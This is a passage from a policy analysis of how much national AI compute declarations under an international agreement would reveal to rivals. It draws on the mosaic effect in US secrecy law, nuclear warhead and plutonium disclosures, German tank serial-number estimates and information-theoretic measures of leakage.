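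Exempting military chips from a declaration may reveal more about them than including them would. Suppose a country has 2.2 million H100e, of which 300,000 are military, and a rival can use trade and production data to estimate the total to within 5 per cent. If the country declares all its chips, the declaration roughly matches the rival's estimate and reveals nothing about the military share. If it declares only the 1.9 million civilian chips, the rival finds a gap of between 190,000 and 410,000 H100e and can reasonably infer that most of it is military. Outside estimates of China's stock are currently too uncertain to support this inference, but new data on domestic chip production could change that.

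A country would reveal even more by changing whether its total includes military chips. If it counted them one year and left them out the next, a rival could estimate how many there were from the drop in the total.

The bigger problem for the agreement is that an exemption would let states hide chips. A state could transfer 200,000 H100e from a company to a military site and report a 9 per cent cut in its total without destroying any chips. In 90 days, those chips could do about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, and the company's own engineers could run the training. Inspectors with no right to enter the site would have trouble proving that the model was civilian.

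A fixed ceiling on exempt chips would limit the damage. The other side could roughly check a ceiling of 20,000 H100e from outside by measuring the power supply of known military sites. A base that drew 400 MW for computing would clearly be over the limit, but a few thousand extra chips would be hard to detect.

An official who mainly wants to conceal the military share should therefore prefer a single total that includes every chip. The military would have to report its total to someone in its own government, and inspectors would still need a way to check for undeclared sites.

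### Whether declarations would help an enemy choose targets

A data centre that helps an army plan operations would be an obvious target in a war, and officials may fear that a declaration would reveal where to strike. A national total can't reveal this because it contains no locations, but a list of sites would, particularly if it gave the capacity of each. For example, if the Pentagon builds its regional centres near combatant commands, a list with capacities could show which command would lose the most computing from a single strike.

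A country's compute total could still affect an enemy's decision about whether to strike its data centres. An enemy who knew China's total, for example, would know that destroying both the Horinger and VNET campuses would leave about 92 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity intact, which could make a strike less attractive. Knowing the total would have the opposite effect in a country where two known sites held most of the chips.

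Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use declarations of who owns large clusters to choose military targets. They answer that a similar risk didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also suggest that deterrence and shielding could reduce the danger.

The comparison shows that rivals can exchange very sensitive locations when they think an agreement is worth it, but data centres differ from nuclear bases in two ways. An attack on a nuclear base would have risked nuclear retaliation, while a state might hope to destroy a data centre with conventional missiles or sabotage without starting a nuclear war. Both countries also kept some missiles on submarines at sea, so a list of bases did not expose their whole arsenal. Data centres, by contrast, can't move, and few are built to withstand an attack.

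Many of the largest civilian sites are already visible in satellite images, however, and a government planning a war could get much better images than Epoch AI's. A list of these sites would mostly confirm what the enemy already knew. Listing is riskier for small military sites that look like ordinary buildings, but a state could include those in its national total without giving their locations.

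## Judging what a declaration adds to what a rival already knows

Suppose China declared its total compute, including remote compute, to within 5 per cent. A US analyst could narrow the range of possible chip stocks about tenfold, but would learn hardly anything about how capable China's best model is. An official deciding what a declaration would reveal therefore has to consider separately how much it would improve each estimate. American officials have long made similar judgements about military secrets, and their experience is a useful starting point.

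### The mosaic effect in US secrecy law

The mosaic effect occurs when individually harmless items reveal something sensitive in combination. The US Atomic Energy Commission warned its staff about this in 1959. A single shipping or production record might cover too little material to need protection, but enough records together could reveal a sensitive total.

Judges later took up the idea. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an appeals court observed that a fact that looks trivial to the uninformed can matter greatly to someone who sees it in context. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), another court called intelligence gathering "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. Both passages appear in Arvin Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, prepared for the US Department of Energy in 1991.

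The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the items don't reveal individually, and that relationship itself meets the normal standard for secrecy. That standard requires an official to be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure would do. The previous order had the same clause. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Navy told its classifiers in 2008 to consider using it more because so much data was passing through its networks.

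How the rule would apply to a compute total depends on where the figure comes from. If every company had published its chip count, anyone could add up the counts, and the government would have trouble arguing that the sum revealed a new relationship. If companies reported to the government in confidence, the total would contain unpublished information, and officials could consider classifying it in the ordinary way. Some totals are already secret for that reason. Fredman (2025), in *The 'Mosaic' Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries*, explains that the number of CIA employees and the pace of hiring are useful to adversaries and often classified themselves. For chips, the equivalents would be the national stock and its growth rate.

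### Secrets that a rival can compile

Quist asks why anyone should classify a compilation if an adversary can make the same one. Secrecy costs money, and classifying information anyone can find makes people take the whole classification system less seriously. In 1956, a Pentagon committee had described the practice as an "attempt to do the impossible".

Quist argues that a compilation of unclassified items should stay unclassified unless the compiler adds something substantive, such as an expert judgement about which items are reliable. If public items add up to a secret, someone made a mistake earlier by releasing one of them. The Atomic Energy Commission had reached the same conclusion about its shipping records. To protect the total, it had to protect enough individual records that nobody could calculate the total from the rest.

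The US Army once treated the readiness rating of a single unit as unclassified, but it refused to give a reporter the ratings of all 168 major combat units. A trial court ordered the Army to release them, reasoning that different people could ask for one rating each. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1982, but by then the Army had classified the single ratings too. A government that wanted to keep its national compute total secret would likewise have to restrict what companies tell investors, customers and planning authorities about their data centres, which would be very hard in the United States.

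Quist also offers a weaker, arithmetical argument. He reasons that if releasing each item does no damage, releasing all of them does none either, because zeros add up to zero. But a national total of chips and a civilian count for the same date together reveal the military stock, though neither does so alone. Quist could reply, consistently with his rule, that the country should have kept one of the two figures secret. But the official who approved the first figure would have had to foresee the second.

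Critics of the mosaic argument worry that officials can use it to keep anything secret. David Pozen, then a law student, wrote the first detailed study of it, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, for the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. According to the abstract, reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but finds that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can disprove. In an interview that year, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he said the argument could extend to "pretty much anything". He cited, for example, a case in which the government used it to close a whole class of deportation hearings, and the court agreed even though it could not see the mosaic itself.

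Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that nobody disputes that insignificant pieces of information can become significant in combination, but that the government's use of this fact to justify withholding information is disputed.

A mosaic claim is easier to judge when it concerns a particular figure. Pozen described *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a reporter wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that don't require immediate notice to the target. The government argued that adversaries could adapt to the pattern of use. The court examined that argument for itself, found it too weak, and ordered the release. An official who objects to a compute declaration should be able to meet a similar test by naming the estimate that a rival could improve and saying roughly by how much.

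### Measuring the gain for each estimate

The calculation has four steps.

1. Write down the strategic estimates that matter and the rival's present 90 per cent range for each, using published estimates and a guess at what the rival's intelligence services know.
2. Add the declaration, at the precision the rival can rely on, and work out the new ranges.
3. Compare the widths of the old and new ranges on a logarithmic scale. The result is the marginal information in bits, where each bit halves the range.
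4. Repeat the calculation with other facts that the rival might plausibly learn later.

The outside estimate of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, so the declared total must include them as well. If the declaration is accurate to within 5 per cent, the analyst's range shrinks by a factor of

ln(4.8 ÷ 1.8) ÷ ln(1.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 9.8

and log₂ 9.8 is about 3.3 bits. The gain would be 2.6 bits if the errors in Zakaria's four sources were independent, because the starting range would then be only 2.2 to 4.0 million.

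The table compares this with other estimates, using the factors assumed in the earlier uncertainty budget. For smuggled chips, it treats the errors in the four sources as independent and roughly bell-shaped.

| Estimate | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock, including remote compute | 1.8–4.8 million H100e | 5% either way | 3.3 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.58 million H100e either way | 0.44 million either way | 0.4 |
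| Computation in the largest training run | factor of 3.6 either way | factor of 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Effective compute of the best model | factor of 5.4 either way | factor of 5.0 | 0.06 |

A rival learns roughly one-fiftieth as much about capability from the declaration as it does about the compute stock. The table omits an ordinary military cluster of 20,000 H100e because a rival could infer almost nothing about it from the total.

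Including remote compute in the declaration also makes it harder to infer how many chips were smuggled. If the declaration covered only chips in China, the analyst's information gain about smuggling would rise to about 1.1 bits, because a wrong estimate of remote compute in Malaysia could no longer explain a surprising total.

The fourth step shows the mosaic effect in numbers. Suppose the rival's spies could tell it, to within a factor of 1.5, what share of the chips went into the largest run and how good the country's algorithms were. The same declaration would then add 0.28 bits about effective compute, over four times as much as before. If the rival instead had good intelligence on the stock itself, the declaration would add less. An official who doesn't know what the rival has should therefore try several assumptions instead of looking for a single worst case.

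Bits also don't measure harm. A rival might gain three bits about a quantity that affects none of its decisions, while a small gain about another quantity could settle whether it tightens export controls. It helps to ask what the rival would do differently with the new range.

Unlike an outsider doing this calculation, the official knows the true total. If that total is near the middle of the rival's range, the declaration mostly confirms what the rival believed. If it is 4.6 million, the rival will raise its central estimate of the stock from 2.8 million, an increase of 64 per cent, and will probably raise its estimate of the largest run as well. A total of 6 million would surprise the rival much more, and its analysts would start looking for a source of chips they had missed.

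Officials could also test a declaration on analysts. Judge Williams, in a case about the FBI's records, recounts that the bureau's director, William Webster, described a test called Operation Mosaic in a 1982 article on the mosaic theory. A government could give one team all the public information about its chips, give a second team the same material plus the draft declaration, and compare their estimates. The second team might find an inference that nobody had thought to put in the table.

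### Open and secretive countries

The same declaration reveals more if the country has been secretive. The next table shows this by varying only how well the rival knows the stock beforehand. The declaration is again accurate to within 5 per cent.

| Rival's uncertainty about the stock beforehand | Gain about the stock (bits) | Gain about effective compute (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% either way | 1.0 | under 0.01 |
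| Factor of 1.63 (outside estimates for China) | 3.3 | 0.06 |
| Factor of 3 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Factor of 10 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

An open country has already revealed most of what a declaration would contain through company accounts, public budgets and press reports on data centres, while a secretive country would reveal it all at once. Two states that sign identical declarations may therefore make very unequal concessions, and the more secretive one has some reason to ask for something else in return. The other side could answer that this secrecy is why it needs the declaration more. When US defence officials released their warhead total in 2010, they complained that they had "quite little visibility" into China's nuclear programmes (U.S. Department of Defense, *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile*, 2010).

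China is less secretive about its chips. The ministry publishes its total every quarter, so a treaty declaration would mainly add a clear definition, the remote compute and some assurance that the number was true. How much a rival learned would depend largely on whether it could check the declaration. If the rival thought the declared figure might be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, combining it with the outside estimates would add only about 0.6 bits of information about the stock, assuming their errors were independent.

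### The American warhead total

On 3 May 2010, the Pentagon announced that the United States had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile on 30 September 2009. The disclosure is a good test of these ideas because outsiders had already published their own estimate. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that his February 2009 estimate was off by only 87 warheads, or less than 2 per cent.

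Officials had helped the estimators by announcing cuts. In 2004 the government said that it would cut the 2001 stockpile nearly in half by 2012. In December 2007 the White House said it had already done so and would cut almost 15 per cent more, and the NNSA (2008), which maintains the warheads, repeated the plan a year later. Outside estimates seem to have been much less accurate before the December 2007 statement. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Today and Tomorrow*, from 2007, projected that the government would withdraw about 4,470 warheads by 2012 and keep roughly 5,500, which implies a stockpile of nearly 10,000 at the time. The official figure for September 2006 was 7,853, though the estimate may have included warheads that officials counted as retired.

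So the total added little in 2010 partly because earlier announcements had already revealed so much of it. An official who checks each statement only against what is already public could approve a series of small disclosures without noticing how much they reveal together.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) listed the size of the stockpile for every year since 1962 and the number of warheads dismantled each year since 1994. It gave only a rough figure, several thousand, for the retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, but anyone can use the two lists to work out how that number changed. In the 2007 fiscal year the stockpile fell by 2,144 warheads and the government dismantled 545, so the number awaiting dismantlement must have grown by about 1,600, assuming that few new warheads entered the stockpile.

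At the press briefing, a reporter suggested that the total including retired warheads was between 8,000 and a little over 9,000. An energy official disputed this without giving another figure. A defence official then said that adding 5,113 and several thousand gives a number "you can pretty well calculate". Norris and Kristensen (2010) estimated in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010* that there were 3,500 to 4,500 retired warheads, for a total of about 8,600 to 9,600.

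The officials did keep the breakdown of the stockpile secret, refusing to say how many warheads were active or how many tactical weapons were in Europe. Norris and Kristensen still had to estimate the split, at 2,468 operational warheads and about 2,600 in reserve. The official total fixed the sum of the two numbers, so overestimating one by 200 would mean underestimating the other by 200, but they could not detect such an error from the total alone.

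The review before the release resembled the procedure above. According to the briefing, intelligence agencies answered increasingly specific questions about what the numbers could reveal, until officials were very confident that publishing them posed no proliferation risk.

The case also shows that a declaration can give rivals more bits without creating more danger. If outsiders knew only that the total was within 10 per cent of their estimate of 5,200, about 1,040 totals were possible, and the exact figure of 5,113 gave them 10 bits. That is three times the gain in the compute example, but no war plan depends on whether a country has 5,113 warheads or 5,200.

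### Why confirming a good guess can matter

Kristensen had estimated the number almost exactly and still called its disclosure a monumental step. He expected it to pressure other nuclear states to publish theirs. Diplomats can use an official figure in ways they can't use an outsider's estimate, for example as the starting point for agreed cuts.

US secrecy rules also treat official confirmation separately from disclosure. Under Executive Order 13526, a leak does not automatically declassify the leaked information. Quist cites Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that allows officials to classify the fact that a compilation is complete or represents an official evaluation, even if every item in it is public.

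A declaration that matches a rival's own estimate helps the rival judge which of its methods work. If China declared a total of 2.8 million H100e, Washington would have more reason to trust the supply count that had produced the same number, including its separate figures for smuggling and domestic production. Those separate figures could still be wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. If the declared total were far from 2.8 million, American analysts would know to look for mistakes in their methods, which might be more useful to them than knowing the total.

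An official figure can also be an admission. Analysts already believe that Chinese companies use a great deal of computing in Malaysia. If Beijing declared that remote compute separately, American politicians who want tighter export controls could quote the Chinese government instead of an analyst's newsletter. Beijing might object to that even if the Commerce Department learned nothing new from the figure.

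### The plutonium inventory

In 1996 the U.S. Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium. It put the 1994 inventory at 99.5 tonnes and gave a single figure, 66.1 tonnes, for the weapons stockpile and the Pantex plant in Texas combined. Pantex assembles and dismantles warheads and stores their plutonium cores, so a reader could not tell how much of the 66.1 tonnes was in working weapons.

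A rival who knew both the amount of plutonium in the stockpile and the number of warheads could divide one by the other to get the average amount per weapon, which would be a clue to the weapons' design. The department may plausibly have combined the categories to hide that average, but this is an inference from the arithmetic, not the department's stated explanation.

In 1996 the number of warheads was still secret for recent years. Once the Pentagon published it in 2010, anyone could try the division:

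| Year | Pantex and stockpile combined | Warheads in the stockpile | Combined plutonium per stockpile warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 66.1 tonnes | 10,979 | 6.0 kg |
| 2009 | 67.7 tonnes | 5,113 | 13.2 kg |

The 2009 inventory comes from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States releases an update of its plutonium inventory* (2012). The last column gives only an upper limit on the average, because some of the plutonium was in retired warheads and stored cores. The limit more than doubled as warheads left the stockpile and their plutonium stayed in the combined category, so the later figure is even less useful to a weapons designer.

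With separate stockpile figures for both years, a rival could have divided the decrease in plutonium by the decrease of 5,866 warheads to estimate the average amount of plutonium in the retired types. Whether or not officials intended it, the combined figure they chose in 1996 still prevented this calculation after the government published the warhead counts fourteen years later.

In another official statement, the NNSA wrote in 2008 that it had removed 61.5 tonnes of plutonium from US stocks, or roughly 7,600 weapons' worth, which is about 8.1 kg each. It also described 374 tonnes of highly enriched uranium as 15,000 weapons' worth, or about 25 kg each. These are almost exactly the standard quantities, 8 kg and 25 kg, that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for its inspections. The NNSA had evidently converted tonnes into weapons with a public rule of thumb, so rivals could learn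 nothing about American designs from its figures.

Chips can move between military and civilian uses, as plutonium moves between warheads and storage. A total that combines both uses doesn't change when a company lends 20,000 chips to the army. But it hides the military share only while rivals are uncertain about the civilian share, and companies publish far more about their data centres than anyone published about the Pantex warhead plant. H100-equivalents (H100e) are somewhat like the NNSA's "weapons' worth", because a state can use a public rule to convert its chips into H100e without disclosing how well they perform in practice.

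The department's books also showed 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than it could measure, a gap equal to 2.5 per cent of all the plutonium the country had produced. If one of the most closely guarded materials in the world can have a discrepancy of that size, an honest count of millions of commercial chips will have one too. A rival should expect this and not treat every small mismatch as cheating.

### German tanks

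In both American cases, the government had a fair idea of what outsiders knew, but Germany in the Second World War did not. Its manufacturers had mostly assigned tank serial numbers in order, and Allied economists used the numbers on captured and destroyed tanks to estimate production.

In the simplest version of the method, the numbers run from 1 to an unknown total N. If an analyst has a random sample of k tanks and the highest number among them is m, a good estimate is

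N ≈ m + m/k − 1

The term m/k is roughly the average gap between the numbers in the sample, and the analyst assumes a similar gap above the highest number. With five tanks and a highest number of 60, the estimate is 60 + 12 − 1 = 71. The typical error is about a sixth of the true total with five tanks and about a twentieth with twenty.

Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, who had worked on the wartime estimates, compared them with captured German records in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947). The figures are for monthly production:

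| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

If Germany had truthfully declared its tank output for June 1941, an enemy relying on conventional intelligence would have learned that its estimate was nearly six times the true figure, while one with the serial numbers would have corrected its estimate by only about 10 per cent. German officials could not have known which kind of enemy they faced. If they had assumed that the Allies knew little, they would have thought the declaration far more revealing than it was.

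The true figure would also have made Germany look weaker than most of its enemies believed. A country whose rivals overestimate it can reassure them by declaring an honest total, but it may lose some of the deterrence their mistake provided. China would be in this position if Washington wrongly believed it had a large "dark pool" of hidden computing power.

A rival could use the serial-number method to estimate how many chips a factory had made if it obtained enough of them and the manufacturer numbered them in order. The method wouldn't show how many chips were still in use or where they were. Huawei could defeat it by assigning numbers at random. Baker and colleagues want some record of who owns which chips, and the designers of an agreement would need to be equally careful about how that record numbered them. If it numbered them in sequence, inspectors who saw a few hundred chips could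 estimate how many the record listed, even if the agreement kept that total confidential.

### How chips differ from weapons

The number of warheads in an arsenal is a fairly good guide to what the arsenal can do, because each warhead works by itself and other states have a rough idea of how powerful it is. Tanks are less uniform, but an army with twice as many can usually cover more ground. A chip's contribution to a model depends on the other chips, the software and the people using it, so a rival that gains the 3.3 bits about the stock learns little about capability. Rivals could therefore infer less from a compute total than they could in historical cases where a total directly revealed military strength.

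Warhead totals also stay accurate for longer than compute totals. The United States had 4,804 warheads in September 2013, according to the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014), only 6 per cent fewer than four years earlier. China's compute total has recently been growing by about 90 per cent a year, or 5 per cent every four weeks. A rival can project the total forward, but the projection gets less reliable every month, so a single compute declaration is useful to a rival for less time than a single warhead count. Regular declarations would keep the estimate precise and also show the growth rate. An official considering annual or quarterly reports should therefore judge what the whole series would reveal before approving the first one.

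## Choosing a total that is useful but reveals little

Suppose a rival thinks a country is equally likely to be above or below a limit on chips. A truthful answer of "below" gives the rival exactly one bit of information about the country's stock, and no report that settles the question can give less. An official therefore can't prove that the country is within the limit without revealing something about its compute, but can choose a figure that reveals little more than that.

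### What "useful" and "uninformative" mean

A declaration is useful if it can change another party's belief about whether the country is complying. It is strategically uninformative if, given what that party already knows, it changes no belief about how capable the country's models are, when better ones will come, or how much compute serves the armed forces. With D for the declaration, K for what the rival already knows and S for those strategic facts, the two conditions are:

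- useful: P(compliance | D, K) ≠ P(compliance | K) for at least one possible D
- uninformative: P(S | D, K) = P(S | K) for every possible D

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A country that declares "at least one chip" reveals nothing strategic, but nobody can tell from this whether it is complying. A full list of its chips, sites and training runs would show whether it is complying, but would also reveal a great deal of strategic information.

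The second condition depends on K, so the same figure can be uninformative to Washington but revealing to a government with fewer satellites. K also grows over time. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a rival can store today's data and analyse it later with better AI. An official may be able to show that a declaration is harmless now, but not that it will still be harmless in ten years.

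### Why a limit on compute brings the conditions into conflict

If an agreement limits the number of chips a country may hold, the stock alone determines whether the country complies. Confirming compliance rules out every stock above the limit. How much this tells a rival about the stock depends on how likely the rival thought compliance was:

bits = −log₂(prior probability of compliance)

| Rival's prior probability of compliance | Information about the stock if confirmed (bits) |
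|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 |

A rival who was already 99 per cent sure learns almost nothing about the stock and gains almost no reassurance. A sceptical rival learns much more about the stock and is much more reassured.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would produce a large disclosure of this kind. Suppose China joined and proved that it had since done no training run above the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The earlier central estimate of China's largest possible run was 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so Washington would learn that China was using less than a hundredth of that for any new model. Estimates of China's existing models would not change, because the draft limits only new training. But forecasts of when better models would arrive would change completely, and the agreement is meant to assure rivals that such models are not being trained.

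A limit on the chip stock reveals much less about capability, because even a precise figure for the stock gave a rival only 0.06 bits of information about the best model's effective compute.

### Whether rounding or noise can remove the leak

Information theorists have worked out when someone can release data without revealing anything about a related secret. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, call this perfect privacy, meaning that the release does not change the recipient's beliefs about the secret. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, treat a case closer to an arms agreement, with separate variables for the source data (here, the stock), the useful fact (compliance) and the secret (capability).

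Perfect privacy is sometimes possible, even under a limit on chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's stock has four equally likely levels, of which the limit allows only the two lowest. The chance that the country has a frontier model is 20 per cent at level 1, then 40, 60 and 80 per cent. An inspector who knows the level sends the rival one of three messages, partly at random:

| Message | When the inspector sends it | Chance of compliance | Chance of a frontier model |
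|---|---|---|---|
| Green | always at level 2, a third of the time at level 4 | 75% | 50% |
| Amber | two-thirds of the time at levels 1 and 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Red | always at level 3, a third of the time at level 1 | 25% | 50% |

Before the message, the rival puts the chances of compliance and of a frontier model at 50 per cent each. A green message raises the chance of compliance to 75 per cent and leaves the other unchanged, so the scheme meets both conditions. But no government would accept it, because a quarter of green messages would come from a country at level 4, the most serious violation possible. The scheme also hides only one fact, and a country that wanted to protect its timeline and military share as well would have even less freedom in choosing the messages.

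Under more realistic assumptions, any informative total leaks something. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if the data and the secret are correlated and jointly follow bell curves, any release that is based on the data alone and carries information about it also reveals something about the secret. The uncertainty budget used that assumption for the logarithms of the stock and effective compute. Rounding the stock or adding noise can therefore reduce the leak, but can't eliminate it while the figure still carries information.

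Rassouli and Gündüz also prove that perfect privacy becomes possible again if whoever prepares the release can use the secret itself. A country could take the logarithm of its stock and subtract the part predicted by its models' capability. The adjusted figure would be independent of capability. But a rival who learned the true stock from satellites or trade data could reverse the subtraction to calculate capability. The adjustment would be most dangerous for a country like China, whose stock outsiders can already estimate fairly well.

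### Figures the rival already has

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their construction of capital ships, the largest warships. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this partly to espionage, which was reliable enough for each power to check the others' ships without inspections. Limits on other weapons would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses.

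A declaration can show whether a country reports honestly, even if a rival already knows the country's stock and therefore whether it is within the limit. Suppose Washington privately knew that China had 2.2 million H100e. A declaration of 2.2 million would reveal nothing new about Chinese AI, while one of 1.5 million would show that Beijing was willing to lie. So if the agreement requires states to report accurately, a declaration helps a rival check compliance with that requirement without revealing more about the country's AI capability.

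Chips are only partly like battleships. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can use satellites and intelligence to see the broad shape of another country's investment in compute and power, but can't reliably find out in detail what its computers are doing. A rival is therefore closer to knowing a country's hardware total than its total training computation, though still not very close in China's case.

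### Rules with little connection to capability

Some rules concern how a country treats its chips rather than how many it has. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, would require all clusters above 16 H100e to be in monitored facilities. A country could declare that 97 per cent of its chips were in such facilities, which would be evidence of compliance without revealing whether it had 100,000 H100e or 5 million.

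A percentage can become revealing, and may be much less reassuring, when the rival knows the total. If the country has 2.2 million H100e, a figure of 97 per cent leaves 66,000 H100e, enough for a 90-day run of about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP on the earlier assumptions.

Barnett describes a last resort that also reveals little. If states don't trust any method of monitoring chips in use, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The inspectors would learn nothing about anyone's models from switched-off chips, but they could count how many the country might switch on again.

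A compute total that is only weakly connected to capability reveals less to rivals, but it also weakens the agreement. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training computation would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. The faster data and algorithms improve, the less a rival learns about capability from a compute total, and the less protection the limit provides.

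### Information both sides want to share

A declaration that reveals strategic facts can still be worth making if both sides prefer to know these facts about each other. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. Neither would have to stop training, but each would get some warning of the other's progress and have less reason to prepare for the worst.

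Daley thinks both countries might want this if they expect development to continue, doubt that a small lead would last, and fear that an emergency response to a surprise would do more harm than secrecy does good. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have good reason to refuse. An American official who thinks a seven-month lead could be decisive will see advance warning as helping Beijing, while one who expects the lead to keep changing hands may welcome it.

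The warning also has to come early enough, because an agreement that reveals a large run only after the model exists and someone has copied it gives a state intelligence but no warning.

Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model, in which one state can arm and the other can monitor it, to explain why such bargains are rare even when both sides would gain. Monitoring must make the chance of catching a cheat high enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat, but it must not reveal so much that the monitored state becomes too vulnerable. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no deal is workable. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, and found that this trade-off had undermined arms control in each.

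Politics as well as technology can change the trade-off. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

### Comparing the candidates

The choice of quantity affects both what an agreement can verify and what a rival learns.

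| Figure | What it helps to verify | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | that factory and sales records account for every chip | the size of the stock, but not its quality |
| H100e | a limit on total hardware | peak arithmetic rate, and so a ceiling on the largest run |
| Training FLOP | a limit on training | how much the country is investing in new models |
| One sum for civilian and military chips | a limit on all hardware, with no exempt sites | how much compute the country could mobilise, but not the present military share |
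| One sum for a group of allies | a limit on the group | the group's strength, and little about its smaller members |
| H100e, reported only to an inspectorate | a limit on total hardware, if the rival trusts the inspectors | whether the country complies, plus anything that leaks |

A chip count is the easiest figure to check against factory records, but it can be a poor guide to computing power. Zakaria estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s and 116,000 H800s. There are nearly thirteen times as many H20s, but they provide less than twice as much computing power (224,000 H100e against 116,000).

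H100e has its own bias. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference because of its memory. A limit set in H100e would encourage states to buy chips like the H20, and rivals would underestimate how many users or AI agents those chips could serve.

An official who wants to hide the quality of a country's chips should avoid publishing both the number of chips and their total computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). Zakaria's legal and domestic items contain about 4.4 million chips, with a combined computing power of 1.37 million H100e, so the average chip is worth 0.31 H100e. A rival could track that ratio to see how quickly the country was replacing old hardware. American officials prevented a similar calculation by combining two categories in their plutonium inventory.

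Training FLOP is the natural unit for a limit on training, but it reveals more than a hardware total does. If a country declared the exact size of its largest training run, rivals' uncertainty about its best model's effective compute would fall from a factor of 5.4 to a factor of 3. That is a gain of 0.6 bits, ten times what they would gain from knowing the exact chip stock. A national total of training FLOP would reveal less than the size of the largest run, but rivals would find it harder to check than a hardware total.

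A combined total for a group of allies hides each country's share, just as a combined total for civilian and military chips hides the military share. It also avoids double counting when a chip's host and user are both in the group. But it hides small members' shares much better than large ones'. If a rival knew that the United States had between 85 and 95 per cent of its group's compute, an exact total would let it estimate the American stock to within about 6 per cent. China has no group of allies with enough chips to hide its own total. If a group exceeded its limit, the total would not show which member was responsible.

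Reporting to an inspectorate keeps the number itself confidential, and it has good precedents. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how almost every state without nuclear weapons declares the amount and location of all its nuclear material to international inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union went further under some treaties and told each other the number, type and location of every weapon the treaty limited. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of either system. But weaker inspections that concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and an inspectorate with an accurate list of declared chips could similarly miss undeclared chips.

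Technology might reduce how much the inspectors learn. Baker and colleagues suggest using computers that both sides have checked. A country could enter detailed records, and the computer would release only a short answer, such as "pass". A rival would still learn whatever the "pass" implies. Daley would also require that the inspected country be able to audit proof of what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this property filterability and thinks it is still conjecture that any system could achieve it against a hostile state.

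### Reporting in bands

A country can reveal less by declaring its compute total as a range. The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses ranges for some chemicals with large industrial uses. Plants report their annual production as 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or more than 100,000.

Suppose an agreement used bands of 1–2, 2–4 and 4–8 million H100e, and a rival's prior range for China was 1.8 to 4.8 million, including remote compute. For simplicity, treat this range as certain to contain the true figure, with equal percentage steps equally likely. The chance of each band is then its share of the range on a logarithmic scale. For the middle band:

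ln(4 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(4.8 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 71%

| Declared band (million H100e) | Rival's prior chance of it | Range left afterwards (million H100e) | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 11% | 1.8–2.0 | 3.2 |
| 2–4 | 71% | 2.0–4.0 | 0.5 |
| 4–8 | 19% | 4.0–4.8 | 2.4 |

The average gain, weighted by probability, is 1.15 bits, about a third of the 3.3 bits from a declaration accurate to 5 per cent. The average hardly depends on the shape of the prior. It is 1.16 bits if every number in the range is equally likely, and 1.05 bits if the range is the middle 90 per cent of a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.

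The average amount of information revealed doesn't help an official who knows the true figure. A country with 2.8 million H100e would reveal half a bit, but one with 1.9 million would reveal more than three bits, because a rival can combine the top of the declared band with the bottom of its own estimated range.

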